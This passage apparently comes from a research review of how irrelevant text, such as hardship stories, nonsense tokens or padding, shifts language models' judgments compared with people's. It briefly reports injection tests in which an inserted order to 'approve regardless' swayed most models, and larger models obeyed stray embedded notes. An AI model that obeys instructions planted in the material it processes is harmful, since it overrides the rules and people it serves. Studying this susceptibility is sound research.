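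People, like models, can therefore be misled by a detail, but this differs from dilution. If the students in the experiment had mistaken an irrelevant detail for a clue, their low and high forecasts would have moved in the same direction. Instead, the forecasts moved closer together. Most of the tests on models can detect wrong answers but not weaker ones, because an arithmetic problem or a request for a secret code has no neutral answer to move toward.

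The effect of "Computers are useful" is harder to explain as a mistaken inference, because the sentence offers no plausible hint about the capital of Germany. The attention heads that pick out cities did not select it, but the model still copied its words forward. At least in small models, then, irrelevant text can affect an answer without anything resembling an inference about why the text is there. A warning that the sentence was useless would correct a mistaken inference, but it might not reduce the copying.

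Only models have taken Akimitsu's exam so far. Giving it to economics students, half of them with the red-herring passages, would allow a direct comparison with people. If the students' scores also fell by 12 points, the passages would be misleading to people as well, and the drop would not be a weakness specific to models.

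## The view that capable models mostly disregard irrelevant material

Some researchers argue that capable models cope well with irrelevant text that is there by accident, and better than people do. Much of the irrelevant text in real files is of this kind, such as a hardship story in a loan application or an old log in an agent's records. The most harmful distractors, by contrast, are often ones that researchers chose for the harm they do. Akimitsu wrote the red herrings in the economics exam to look relevant, and Kukreja and colleagues gave each of their examples the irrelevant sentence that did the most damage. When Kukreja and colleagues chose sentences at random instead, they found the same pattern inside the models but less damage.

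### A credit score of 672

Chun and Elkins make the strongest case for this view. They had eight models decide grade appeals, loan applications and emergency triage under written rules. In one case, the rules require a credit score of at least 680 and the applicant's score is 672, so the correct decision is a refusal. The models saw this case in three versions:

- with an emotional story about housing insecurity and personal danger
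- with a neutral passage of nearly the same length, for example about a botanical garden
- with the credit score changed to 700, which makes approval correct

The changed score is a positive control. A model that refused everyone would also seem unaffected by sad stories, but it would still refuse when the score changed.

Chun and Elkins wrote nine such cases, with stories of three strengths, and collected 16,564 valid answers. Approvals were 0.1 percentage points less common with the emotional stories than with the neutral passages, with a 95% range from −1.7 to +1.4 points. The most intense stories had no clearer effect than the mildest. When the evidence changed, the models gave the correct new decision 82.2% of the time. Most failures were in two grade appeals that depend on what counts as documentation, and four of the loan and triage cases had pass rates of 97% to 100%.

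They express the effect as Cohen's h, which measures the gap between two proportions:

h = 2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₂

The models' effect size (h) was 0.003. Chun and Elkins put the human figure at 0.3 to 0.8, about a hundred times larger. If 35% of applicants succeed with neutral text, the models' h means that about 35.1% succeed with the story, and the human range means that about 50% to 74% do.

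Instructions to ignore the stories made the test easier for the models. Without those instructions, the stories raised approvals by 1.0 point. In a separate test, Chun and Elkins deleted the rules that exclude hardship stories and placed the story among the facts of the case, which raised approvals by 2.4 points. Neither increase is distinguishable from zero, but the range for the second reaches 5.8 points, so that effect could exceed the 3 points they treat as negligible.

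An extension to immigration cases gave similar results. Six of the eight models approved exactly as many applicants with the emotional stories as with neutral text, and accounts of torture in an asylum case did not change any model's decisions. Llama-3-8B, one of the smallest models, was the exception, with approvals rising by 6.1 points.

The models' robustness to sad stories does not extend to out-of-place commands. Adding a line that told them to approve regardless raised approvals from 33.8% to 84.8%, and only Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted it.

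### The comparison with people

The human figures come from separate studies of different tasks. Some are from framing experiments, which reword relevant information about the same options without adding anything irrelevant. In the best-known one, 72% of people chose a treatment program under one description and 22% chose it under another.

The closest comparison is with jurors. *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* (Steblay, Hosch and colleagues, 2006) combined 48 studies with 8,474 participants and found that inadmissible evidence moved verdicts toward the side it favored. But inadmissible evidence can be a very good guide to what happened. An illegally obtained confession may well be true, and a juror who is swayed by it disobeys the judge without misreading the evidence. A hardship story, by contrast, has no bearing on whether 672 is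 less than 680. Loan officers with the same checklist might also refuse nearly every time, and Chun and Elkins say that testing people on the same cases is the most important next step.

One older model, GPT-4o, has been compared with human judges on the same task. Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave it a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had already decided in an experiment. The materials varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o and sympathy did not, while the judges showed the opposite pattern. Prompts designed to make the model behave more like a judge did not work.

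This is better evidence than the loan comparison, but law students in the same experiment responded much as GPT-4o did. Some people can disregard sympathy too, so the difference between GPT-4o and the judges may lie partly in how experienced judges see their job. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner suggests that the model's strict rule-following may also be a weakness. Judges who think sympathy should count would not consider it irrelevant context.

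### What a yes-or-no answer can hide

Chun and Elkins compared emotional text with neutral text but did not test a version with no added text. If the hardship story and the botanical garden passage weakened a model's judgment equally, their method would show no effect. One of their sample neutral passages also includes a request for a decision based strictly on the admissible information and the rules, so it serves as a useful reminder as well as filler. Their main result is therefore that emotional text does no more harm than neutral text, which leaves open whether both do some harm.

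A yes-or-no decision under a clear rule can also hide dilution. Suppose a model's margin in favor of refusing the loan is 10, so it refuses in 99.995% of runs. If the added text halved the margin, the model would still refuse in 99.3% of runs, and 20 runs would most likely produce 20 refusals. The models did not state their confidence, so Chun and Elkins used answer length as a substitute. Answers averaged 164 tokens with the stories and 161 with neutral text, but a model can become less sure without writing more.

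A recorded decision can also fail to show a drop like the one Kukreja and colleagues measured in the score of "Berlin". That score fell whether the irrelevant sentence was about mechanics, another country or a different fact about the same country.

The effect of emotional stories was less clear when a rule required judgment. In one extra case, a student had finished 40% of an assignment and the rule asked for "substantial progress". The story raised approvals by 8.2 points, with a range from −1.5 to +17.9. Two models accounted for the increase: Llama-3-8B, which rose by 50 points, and Grok 4.1 Fast, which rose by 37. Each figure is based on about 40 answers, and this was the largest effect among many comparisons, so chance may explain part of it.

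Contested criminal cases leave more room for judgment. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, Wu (2026) had 20 models play jurors in 500 invented cases and scored the severity of each verdict from 0 to 15. An emotional statement from the defendant made GPT-5.5's verdict milder in 8.8% of decisions and harsher in 9.0%, and left it unchanged in the rest. Average severity rose by only 0.11 points. Gemini 3 Flash's verdicts became milder more often than harsher, in 15.0% of decisions compared with 5.3%.

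Not all of these changes are errors. Many of the statements contain relevant claims, such as that the victim attacked first, and some verdicts would probably have changed if the models had answered the same question twice. But the example shows that an average can stay nearly steady even when 18% of decisions change.

Models' damage awards and ratings can also shift when their verdicts stay the same. In *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, Sierra Liu (2026) asked five models from 2025 how much a company should pay for discriminating against its employees. They awarded 1.6 to 3.0 times as much when the company was prestigious, compared with 3 times in the human benchmark. Larger awards may be partly justified if prestigious companies pay higher salaries. In another case, changing an expert witness's university between Yale and Ohio State shifted the models' ratings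 of how likely a death sentence was by 0.1 to 0.6 points on a 10-point scale, and people's ratings by 1.5 points. The models usually shifted less than people, which supports the view that they disregard more irrelevant material, but verdicts alone would not have shown these shifts.

### Ten thousand tokens of nonsense

Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, included the missing comparison with no added text. They placed 10,000 tokens of pseudo-words, such as "grfogdm" and "dhnypju", before questions from four tests: MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects), GPQA (graduate-level science), Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions from many fields) and SimpleQA (short factual questions). Each model answered each question 20 times without the nonsense and 20 times with it, using ten different passages of nonsense. The models ran with reasoning off,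 or at the lowest setting if it could not be turned off.

GPT-5.5's average accuracy changed by at most 0.9 points on any of the tests, and GPT-5.4's by at most 2.1. But accuracy on individual questions often rose or fell much more. Zhang and colleagues measure this by calculating, for each question, the change Δᵢ in the share of correct answers. They then define:

- **Instability:** the average size of Δᵢ over all questions, ignoring whether it is a gain or a loss
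- **Worst-tail degradation:** the average loss among the 10% of questions with the largest losses

Suppose a test has ten questions and the nonsense has no effect on eight of them. On the ninth, the model goes from 18 correct answers out of 20 to 6, and on the tenth it goes from 4 to 16. The changes are −0.6 and +0.6, so average accuracy stays the same. Instability is (0.6 + 0.6) / 10 = 12%. The worst tenth of the test is the ninth question, so worst-tail degradation is 60%.

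Both measures would usually be above zero even if the nonsense had no effect, because two sets of 20 random answers seldom match exactly. Zhang and colleagues estimated this noise by repeatedly drawing both sets from the answers to prompts without nonsense, then subtracted it. For GPT-5.5 on MMLU-Pro, the correction lowered instability from 4.6% to 2.4% and worst-tail degradation from 20.6% to 10.0%. The table gives the corrected figures.

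| Model | Average change, MMLU-Pro (points) | Instability, MMLU-Pro | Worst-tail degradation, MMLU-Pro | Largest average change on any test (points) | Largest worst-tail degradation on any test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | +0.3 | 2.4% | 10.0% | −0.9 | 12.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | −2.1 | 4.6% | 26.2% | −2.1 | 26.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.0 | 4.3% | 19.7% | −0.9 | 22.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.2 | 4.8% | 15.9% | −5.9 | 27.4% |
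| Grok 4.20 | +0.1 | 5.4% | 21.4% | −1.1 | 22.7% |
| Mistral Large 3 | −3.6 | 8.3% | 47.3% | −3.6 | 53.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | −0.6 | 3.6% | 15.3% | −2.1 | 15.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | +2.3 | 5.9% | 17.6% | +8.5 | 34.4% |

The MMLU-Pro figures mean that GPT-5.5 would get about ten more answers wrong on the worst-affected 100 of 1,000 questions, and gains on the rest would offset them. Averages did change for some other models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost 5.9 points on SimpleQA, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gained 8.5 on GPQA.

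Some of the changed answers were to simple questions. GPT-5.4 had to compute 22 / 2 + 9. After the nonsense, it wrote that 11 + 9 = 19. Without the nonsense, it also began with 19 but corrected itself to 20. Another question asked for the lowest price at which a saw manufacturer avoids a short-term loss, where the direct cost is $13 and overhead is $10. GPT-5.4 wrongly added the two without the nonsense and correctly answered $13 with it. This gain was as accidental as the loss on the sum, because random letters can't have given the model any relevant information.

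### Different models, different questions

A developer probably can't use one model to find fragile questions that need extra care in another. Zhang and colleagues correlated the changes on each question between every pair of models, and the average correlation on MMLU-Pro was 0.00. The worst-affected tenth of questions for one model overlapped with another model's only slightly more than two random tenths would.

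Noise does not explain the lack of correlation between models. When Zhang and colleagues split one model's answers into random halves, the changes in the two halves had an average correlation of 0.73 on MMLU-Pro, so the pattern is fairly stable within a model. They calculate that a true correlation of 0.30 between models would still have appeared as at least 0.22.

They also looked for ways to predict which questions the nonsense would affect. Ambiguous wording did not predict how much performance on a question would change. A model's uncertainty without the nonsense, measured by how much its repeated answers varied in correctness, modestly predicted the size of the change (a correlation of 0.21), but not whether it would be a gain or a loss. A developer could use this uncertainty to choose which answers to recheck, but would miss many of the affected ones because the correlation is weak.

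### Length and reasoning effort

Even ten tokens of nonsense produced some instability, and more text generally made it worse. GPT-5.4's worst-tail degradation kept growing up to 10,000 tokens, while GPT-5.5's stopped growing after 100. The affected questions also changed with the amount of text. For GPT-5.4, the changes caused by 10 tokens had a correlation of 0.59 with those caused by 100 tokens, but only 0.08 with those caused by 10,000.

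With GPT-5.4, earlier questions and answers from the same test produced more instability than random web pages, random tokens or pseudo-words. The changes on individual questions were partly shared between kinds of text, with an average correlation of 0.37 on MMLU-Pro. Random web pages and earlier questions can contain related material by chance, so pseudo-words are the purest test of irrelevant text.

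Reasoning helped considerably. Moving GPT-5.4 from no reasoning to low reasoning sharply reduced both measures and brought it close to GPT-5.5. GPT-4.1 has no reasoning mode, but asking it to think step by step reduced instability on MMLU-Pro from 4.3% to 1.3% and worst-tail degradation from 19.7% to 6.4%. On SimpleQA, worst-tail degradation fell only from 11.8% to 7.6%, perhaps because extra steps can correct a sum more easily than a misremembered fact.

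Further reasoning did not consistently improve results. Raising the reasoning setting from medium to high did not reduce worst-tail degradation for GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5. At the high setting, GPT-5.4 made few calculation errors but still sometimes solved the wrong problem or applied the wrong rule.

### Why this is neither dilution nor full robustness

Dilution could produce changes in both directions. If nonsense made every answer less certain, accuracy would tend to fall on questions a model usually gets right and rise on those it usually gets wrong. But models presumably find many of the same questions easy or hard, so the changes should be correlated across models, and they are not. Dilution should also affect the same weakly supported answers more and more as the text grows, but GPT-5.4's changes at 10 tokens barely predict its changes at 10,000. A direct test would check whether the original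 accuracy on each question predicts the direction of its change.

The pattern fits the definition of instability much better. It is also hard to explain as distraction, since random letters contain no suggestion a model could follow. Zhang and colleagues note that copying words from the context can't fully explain the effect either, because the pseudo-words have so little in common with the questions or answers. They do not propose a mechanism.

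A model is not fully robust if irrelevant material changes its individual answers, even when its average score stays the same. For an agent, one changed answer may lead to an action that later steps can't undo.

Chun and Elkins found few such changes in their rule-bound cases. Decisions differed in 194 of 6,734 matched pairs (2.9%), with 88 changes toward approval and 106 away from it. Some of these differences would have occurred without any story, because the models' answers were partly random. In a smaller trial with more persuasive stories, they report differences in 43% of pairs, although the approval rate barely moved. The 43% may reflect how they paired the answers, because if about a third of all answers are approvals, two answers drawn at random from the whole set will disagree about 45% of the time.

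### Are newer models steadier?

Zhang and colleagues' results for GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 suggest real but uneven progress. GPT-5.5 was clearly steadier than GPT-5.4 on MMLU-Pro, but GPT-5.4 was no steadier than the older GPT-4.1, although it was more accurate.

The training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot can also make a model less stable. Zhang and colleagues tested two small models before and after this training, using 1,000 tokens of irrelevant text. Worst-tail degradation on MMLU, an easier relative of MMLU-Pro, rose from 13.7% to 21.3% for Qwen3.5-9B and from 24.5% to 40.7% for Gemma 4 12B. Gemma had more correct answers to lose after training because its accuracy had risen from 58.5% to 78.5%, but Qwen's degradation increased even though its accuracy hardly changed.

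Greater capability may even make some irrelevant text more harmful. *The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026) describes tests in which models worked on text containing stray notes that looked like instructions, such as "output as latex". Smaller models treated the notes as part of the text, while larger ones were more likely to follow them. Chun and Elkins found similar obedience when they inserted an order to approve. Following such instructions is a different weakness from being swayed by a hardship story.

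More recently, *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (November 2026) reported results for a model without chatbot training. Documents that did not contain the answer lowered its score on factual questions by 30% to 40%, compared with questions without documents. After the model was trained on examples with irrelevant context, the loss was 10%. The test may exaggerate the problem, because the prompt first showed the model four questions whose answers were in the accompanying documents, which implied that the fifth answer would be too.

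OpenAI has since released GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, so GPT-5.5 no longer shows the best that models can do. Astra's nearly perfect retrieval scores show that it can find one passage in a very long conversation, but they don't measure whether putting nonsense before an ordinary question changes the model's answer.

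## Which way irrelevant text moves a model's judgment

One of the three views predicts that irrelevant text will move a model's judgments toward neutral, another that it will move them toward whatever the text suggests, and the third that it will not move them on average. A few studies from 2026 measure the direction, and their results differ, partly because the models were given different tasks.

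### Which patient description is complete enough

Watanabe and colleagues came closest to testing dilution. They gave models pairs of short patient descriptions and asked which one contained enough information to settle a clinical question. The questions came from 15 scoring systems that doctors use. One of them, CHADS₂, estimates the risk of stroke in people with an irregular heartbeat. It gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or older, and two points for a previous stroke. Patients with two or more points are at high risk.

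Both descriptions leave out some items. One case is still decidable, because an 80-year-old with heart failure already has two points and is at high risk whatever else is true. The other patient has high blood pressure but neither heart failure nor diabetes. That case is undecidable because the description omits age and stroke history, so the score could be anything from 1 to 4.

Watanabe and colleagues then added a few words to one of the two descriptions. Some additions were irrelevant, such as a remark that the patient's mother had osteoarthritis. Others filled in a missing item that the score uses, without changing which case was decidable. For example, giving the second patient's age as 68 rules out the point for age, but a past stroke would still raise the score from 1 to 3. Both kinds averaged 8 tokens, in descriptions of about 41. The table shows how often GPT-5.5 chose the wrong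 case across 120 pairs with reasoning off.

| Added text | Added to the decidable case | Added to the undecidable case |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.2% | 34.2% |
| Irrelevant sentence | 47.5% | 26.7% |
| Relevant item | 23.3% | 52.5% |

The irrelevant sentence made GPT-5.5 less likely to choose the case that contained it. The error rate therefore rose when that case was the right answer and fell when it was the wrong one. Adding irrelevant text only to undecidable cases would have made the text appear to improve judgment.

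This looks like weakened evidence, because the same facts about the patient moved the model less toward judging the question settled. The relevant items had the opposite effect, making a description seem more complete even when the question remained open, which Watanabe and colleagues call factor coverage bias. Lopes's version of averaging, with its neutral first impression, predicts both results. Another useful item helps outweigh the first impression, while a useless one pulls the judgment back toward it.

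The other explanations fit less well. If the model had counted the osteoarthritis as a scored item, it should have rated the description more complete, as it did with real items. Pure instability would not consistently favor one case. Length alone can't explain the direction, since relevant additions of the same length had the opposite effect. Adding 8 tokens to a prompt of about 140 is too small a change to disperse attention much.

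Models rated the problems with Akimitsu's red herrings as slightly easier, so the red herrings may have had the reverse effect. Perhaps added text makes a problem seem better specified only when the text looks relevant.

The result is still not dilution in the strict sense. The models chose between two cases without stating a probability, and when the sentence was in the undecidable case, their error rate moved further from 50% rather than toward it. The sentence seems to have made one description look less complete, but a bias against padded text would produce the same pattern.

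Longer additions help test that possibility. Watanabe and colleagues take the error rate with text added to the undecidable case and subtract the rate with text added to the decidable one. A positive difference means the added text drew the model toward the case containing it, and a negative difference means it pushed the model away. The table gives this difference in percentage points, with reasoning off.

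| Model | Relevant item, 8 tokens | Irrelevant, 8 tokens | Irrelevant, 43 tokens | Irrelevant, 127 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | +29 | −21 | −28 | −23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +17 | −17 | −19 | −34 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +27 | −36 | −62 | −68 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | +8 | −34 | −55 | −67 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | +14 | −19 | −33 | −57 |

Irrelevant text shifted all five models toward the unpadded description. With 127 tokens of padding, Qwen3.5-27B chose the unpadded description about 84% of the time, whether or not it was the right one. It could have simply picked the shorter description without weighing any evidence. For GPT-5.5, one short irrelevant sentence had nearly the full effect, which is closer to how people react to a single useless remark.

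Each scoring system had only one irrelevant text per length, so all the 8-token results come from 15 sentences, which one doctor checked. Watanabe and colleagues chose side-by-side comparison partly because it amplifies superficial cues. They did not test whether a model shown a single patient would judge the padded description less complete.

### A gap that closes and a gap that opens

Graded answers allow a more direct test. Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, asked more than 20 models for probabilities from 0 to 100 about events with two possible causes. Suppose a car won't start, and the cause may be a flat battery or an empty tank. Someone who learns that the tank is empty should think a flat battery less likely, because the empty tank already explains the problem. Psychologists call this explaining away. Its strength is the probability of a flat battery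 when the tank is full minus its probability when the tank is empty.

Dettki and colleagues added either placeholder Latin or sentences from a different problem, such as one about interest rates. This moved the two probabilities closer together for many models, as happened with people's forecasts for the idle and the hardworking student, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's probabilities hardly changed.

But the irrelevant text also made probabilities differ where they should have been equal. Before anyone has tried to start the car, the fuel level has no bearing on whether the battery is flat. With the added text, models more often gave different probabilities for a flat battery depending on how much fuel was in the tank. Dilution weakens the effect of evidence, so it can't explain this error. The added text seems to have made the models worse at applying the relationships between the causes, which could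 also explain why the first gap narrowed. The study has no human answers for the versions with irrelevant text, so it can't show whether people would make both errors.

### No new evidence and an old estimate

In *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, Zeng and Zhang (2026) found that neutral evidence did not move their model at all, which at first appears to contradict Watanabe and colleagues. They tested Qwen3-8B, a small model, with visible reasoning off. It estimated the probability that an intensive-care patient would need a ventilator within 24 hours. In 4,545 cases, they gave the model its earlier assessment and then one of several kinds of update.

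| Update | Average change in estimated risk (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Much worse breathing measurements | +45.21 |
| Much better breathing measurements | −25.55 |
| The old measurements again | 0.74 in either direction |
| A statement that there were no new measurements | 0 |

The last row is weak evidence against dilution, because the "neutral" update only told the model that there was nothing new. Albertazzi and colleagues gave people a similar message in their Story No Info condition, and resets to 0.5 became rare, so people would probably do well on this test too. Qwen3-8B also had to state whether it was keeping or revising its earlier assessment, and with no new measurements it could keep the assessment by copying the number. No update contained the kind of detail that dilutes human judgments, such as the patient's hobbies.

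The earlier estimate had much more influence. In another experiment, Zeng and Zhang changed only the number presented as the model's previous estimate. Raising it from 10% to 90% raised the new estimate by 26.2 points on average. An equivalent test on patients who might need drugs to support their blood pressure produced a 24.5-point rise. The 26.2-point rise is about a third of the 80-point change, so on average Qwen3-8B behaved as though it gave the supplied number that much weight.

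Zeng and Zhang had made the number up and gave no reasons for it, so it carried no information about the patient. The model had no way to detect this, and a real earlier estimate might well deserve some weight. Qwen3-8B also had little else to rely on. Without an earlier estimate, it ranked a patient who would need a ventilator above one who wouldn't only about 54.5% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A model that predicted better from the measurements might rely less on the earlier number, but Zeng and Zhang ran this experiment only on Qwen3-8B.

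The estimates moved toward the supplied number, which was sometimes above neutral and sometimes below. This fits the view that models follow the content they are given. If the supplied number were always 50%, however, high and low estimates would both move toward the middle, which would look exactly like dilution. To distinguish this effect from dilution, an experiment needs irrelevant material that suggests extreme answers as well as moderate ones.

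*Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) describes a test that added clinically irrelevant text to developing medical cases. Other versions of the same cases repeated evidence the model had already seen. The model's next response about the diagnosis differed between the two versions in 5.5% to 34.4% of comparisons, although neither addition contained new evidence. These percentages don't include the direction of the differences, so we can't tell from them whether the models became less sure or favored a particular disease.

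Stronger misleading evidence for a wrong diagnosis increased the models' belief in it and lowered final accuracy by up to 26.7 points. The extra belief persisted after all the genuine evidence had arrived. But a false clue about a disease is relevant, so this result doesn't settle how models treat irrelevant details.

### Judgments that start in the wrong place

Dilution is a change from the judgment a model would have made without the irrelevant text, and that judgment may already be too cautious or too extreme. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, measured this with a coin whose probability of landing heads was unknown. Seven models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, saw up to 100 flips and predicted the next one. If every bias is equally likely at the start, the correct probability of heads is:

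(1 + number of heads) / (2 + number of flips)

After 75 heads in 100 flips, this is 76 / 102 = 0.745. The smaller models often stayed too close to 0.5, like the cautious people in Shanteau's bead experiment. The larger ones often overshot toward 0 or 1. They also went to extremes when sorting patients into four levels of urgency. Even when patients described their symptoms accurately, the seven models labeled between 54% and 95% of the "urgent" cases as emergencies.

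The coin task doesn't test dilution, because it has no neutral evidence. Every flip is informative about a coin that could have any bias. But the results affect how to interpret a test that does. If a model overshoots to 0.95 and irrelevant text brings it down to 0.80, its answer has become more accurate. A small model that is already near 0.5 has little room to move, so it may appear immune. The same shift toward 0.5 could therefore help one model, harm another and go unnoticed in a third. Sanborn and colleagues raised a similar problem with the human experiments, where judgments were sometimes worse without the useless details.

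Even the layout of the evidence affected the size of the errors. Qwen 2.5 3B's estimates were off by an average of 26.4 points when each flip arrived in its own message, 15.3 points with ten flips per message, and 18.2 points with all 100 flips in one message. A researcher who adds useless details in a separate message could therefore mistake an effect of the extra message for an effect of the details.

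### A steady probability and an unsteady choice

Zheng (2026), in *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, measured models' stated probabilities and their choices in the same experiment and got different results from the two. Eight OpenAI models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, repeatedly chose between a bond and a stock. The bond always paid $3. The stock gained or lost $10, with a 75% chance of a gain if the stock was good and 25% if it was bad. If *p* is the probability that the stock is good, its expected payoff is 10*p* − 5 dollars, which exceeds the bond's $3 only when *p* is above 0.8.

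Before each choice, the model received a picture of, for example, a cheerful investor or a weeping athlete, and described the memories the picture brought to mind. The instructions described the picture as unrelated to the investment. After the choice, the model received the stock's performance and estimated the probability that the stock was good.

The models chose the stock less than 40% of the time after the gloomiest pictures and about 52% of the time after the happiest. In Zheng's regression, the rate of choosing the stock rose by 1.68 percentage points for each tenth of the range of moods, or 16.8 points over the full range. The stated probability rose by only 0.03 points per step, which is indistinguishable from zero, and stayed close to the correct value. Someone who looked only at the probabilities would therefore miss the pictures' effect on the models' choices.

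The models' choices followed the mood of the picture, so this is distraction and not dilution. The picture seems to have affected the choices through the memories the models had just written, which were still in context when they chose. Once Zheng accounted for how positive those memories were, the picture itself no longer had a clear effect on the choice.

However, the order of the questions may explain part of the contrast. The models chose soon after seeing the picture but gave their probability later, after seeing the stock's result. When Zheng asked for the probability immediately after the picture, the picture had a small but measurable effect on it too, though the effect on choices was still much larger. Even without pictures, the models' choices were only loosely tied to their probability estimates, since they bought the stock more often than those estimates justified. The GPT-5 models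 showed a smaller gap between estimate and choice, and the pictures affected them less.

### A direct test with the student materials

Nobody appears to have published a replication of the 1981 student experiment that uses language models in place of students. It would be cheap to run, and it would measure which way irrelevant text moves a model's judgment, using materials that psychologists have already used on people.

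Each description would say that Robert studies either 3 or 31 hours a week. It would come in four versions:

- the study hours alone
- the hours and several useless facts, for example that Robert is honest and plays tennis
- the hours and a passage of the same length that has nothing to do with Robert, such as a description of a building
- the hours and a passage of the same length that only states, in various ways, that nothing more is known about him

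A fifth version would omit both the hours and the facts, to find the model's own neutral forecast, which may differ from the 3.0 that Tetlock and Boettger gave their participants as the average grade. The second and third versions should each be written at several lengths, to show whether any effect grows with the amount of text. Each description should go into a fresh context, because a model that had seen both the idle and the hardworking Robert could compare them.

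The model would then forecast Robert's average grade on a scale from 0 to 4, to two decimal places. A grade forecast is better than a choice between "pass" and "fail", which could hide a large shift. It may also be better than a probability. Jhang (2026) points out in *Hearsay or Fact?* that models asked for a single probability often answer near 0% or 100%, and that an estimate already at 100% can't rise. Averaging five weighted estimates made such extreme answers less common in all 15 setups Jhang tested, but in some it also made the models respond less to new information. Few students average exactly 0 or 4, so a grade forecast should leave room for movement without the need to average several estimates.

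Two calculations would then distinguish the main possibilities. The first takes the gap between the 31-hour and 3-hour forecasts with the useless facts and divides it by the gap without them. A result below 1 means the facts weakened the effect of the study hours. The second measures the change in the average of the two forecasts, which shows whether the facts pushed both in the same direction. The table shows invented results that would support each view, assuming a neutral forecast of 3.00 and forecasts of 2.20 and 3.60 from the hours alone.

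| 3 hours, with useless facts | 31 hours, with useless facts | Unrelated text of the same length | View supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.52 | 3.36 | Has much less effect | Models dilute evidence as people do |
| 2.52 | 3.36 | Has the same effect, which grows with length | Length or dispersed attention weakens the evidence |
| 2.40 | 3.80 | Has little effect | Irrelevant content misleads models |
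| 2.20 | 3.60 | Has little effect | Models disregard irrelevant material |

In the first two rows, the gap falls from 1.40 to 0.84, or 60% of its original size. In the third row, the model treats the facts as evidence of ability, so both forecasts rise by 0.20 and the gap stays the same. Ruling out instability in the last row would also require repeated forecasts to be no more scattered with the facts than without them.

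One set of facts would not be enough, because if honesty raises both forecasts and tennis lowers both, the effects could cancel out in the average, as if neither fact had any effect. With dozens of sets, a researcher could compare the 3-hour and 31-hour forecasts for each set separately. Some facts should fit the picture of an idle student and others should clash with it, since Peters and Rothbart found that the fit can determine whether a detail weakens or strengthens people's predictions. The researcher should also have the model rate, in separate contexts, how well each fact predicts grades, because a fact that students consider useless may be informative to a model trained on statistics about tennis players.

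The original experiment is probably in models' training data, so a prompt about Robert and his study hours might produce the textbook answer. New versions with different names, predictors and outcomes would reduce this risk. For example, the model could forecast a salesperson's results from the number of customers they call each week. If dilution appeared with the new materials but not with the old ones, training on the original experiment would be the likely reason for the difference.

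People should take the same test as the models, with the same wording, because the 1981 result is not a safe benchmark: the published attempt to replicate dilution in grade predictions found no effect. If neither people nor models showed dilution, the materials would be too weak to compare them. If only people showed it, that would be a real difference between them, at least for judgments of this kind.

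## Whether more thought or an instruction to ignore helps

Tetlock and Boettger found that irrelevant details weakened judgments more when people had a reason to think hard, which is the opposite of what we would expect if carelessness were the cause.

### People who have to justify their answers

Each of the 160 students in the experiment forecast Robert's grades and judged how likely David was to be a child abuser. Before they read anything, half of them learned that their answers would be anonymous. The other half expected a tape-recorded interview about how they had formed their impressions. Psychologists call this pressure to justify oneself "accountability".

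The students received one of four kinds of evidence. One group saw only the useful facts, such as Robert's three hours of study a week, and a second also saw the useless ones. A third group saw supporting facts, for example that Robert finds most of his courses boring, and a fourth saw opposing facts, for example that he finds them extremely interesting. The table shows how far the predictions were, on average, from the neutral answer, which was 3.0 for grades and 6 for David. Each figure combines high and low predictions from 20 students.

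| Evidence | Grades, not accountable | Grades, accountable | Child abuse, not accountable | Child abuse, accountable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful facts only | 0.575 | 0.62 | 2.35 | 2.55 |
| With useless facts | 0.315 | 0.11 | 1.45 | 0.45 |
| With opposing facts | 0.175 | 0.075 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| With supporting facts | 0.67 | 0.78 | 2.65 | 3.65 |

The useless facts reduced the distance from neutral by 45% for grades and 38% for child abuse without accountability, and by 82% in both tasks with it. Accountable students moderated their grade forecasts almost as much after reading about tennis and honesty as after reading real evidence against their first impression.

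Students who had to defend their answers made much more moderate predictions when the extra facts were useless. With only the useful facts, their predictions were about as extreme as everyone else's, and with supporting facts they were more extreme. They reported slightly less confidence overall, so they may have felt more cautious, but caution can't explain this pattern because a preference for safe answers near the middle would have moderated their predictions whatever they read.

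The students' written thoughts suggest a better explanation. One accountable student took Robert's short relationships as a sign of emotional instability, which would hurt his grades. Another thought his cheerfulness showed superficiality, and a third thought playing sports showed energy, which would help his grades. Tetlock and Boettger had raters score the complexity of these thoughts from 1 to 7. Among students given the useless facts, those who were accountable averaged 2.10 and the others 1.50. Students with more complex thoughts also made more moderate forecasts, but complexity statistically explained only part of the effect of accountability.

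These interpretations alone don't produce dilution, because a mistaken clue should move the low and high forecasts in the same direction. Perhaps the students gave the study hours less weight once they had several other supposed clues to combine, as averaging predicts.

Findings differ on whether accountability changes the dilution effect in auditors, who routinely have to justify their work. *The impact of accountability on the processing of nondiagnostic evidence* (Favere-Marchesi and Pincus, 2006) reports that earlier audit studies found no change in the size of the effect. Its own experiment with internal auditors found that accountability affected both how often dilution occurred and how large it was.

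### Warning people, or having them remove the useless facts

A warning might work better than extra thought if people use irrelevant details because they assume someone chose them for a reason. In 1996, Tetlock, Jennifer Lerner and Boettger varied whether participants believed the information had been screened for relevance. Accountable participants stopped diluting when they learned that nobody had screened it, but those who weren't accountable still diluted.

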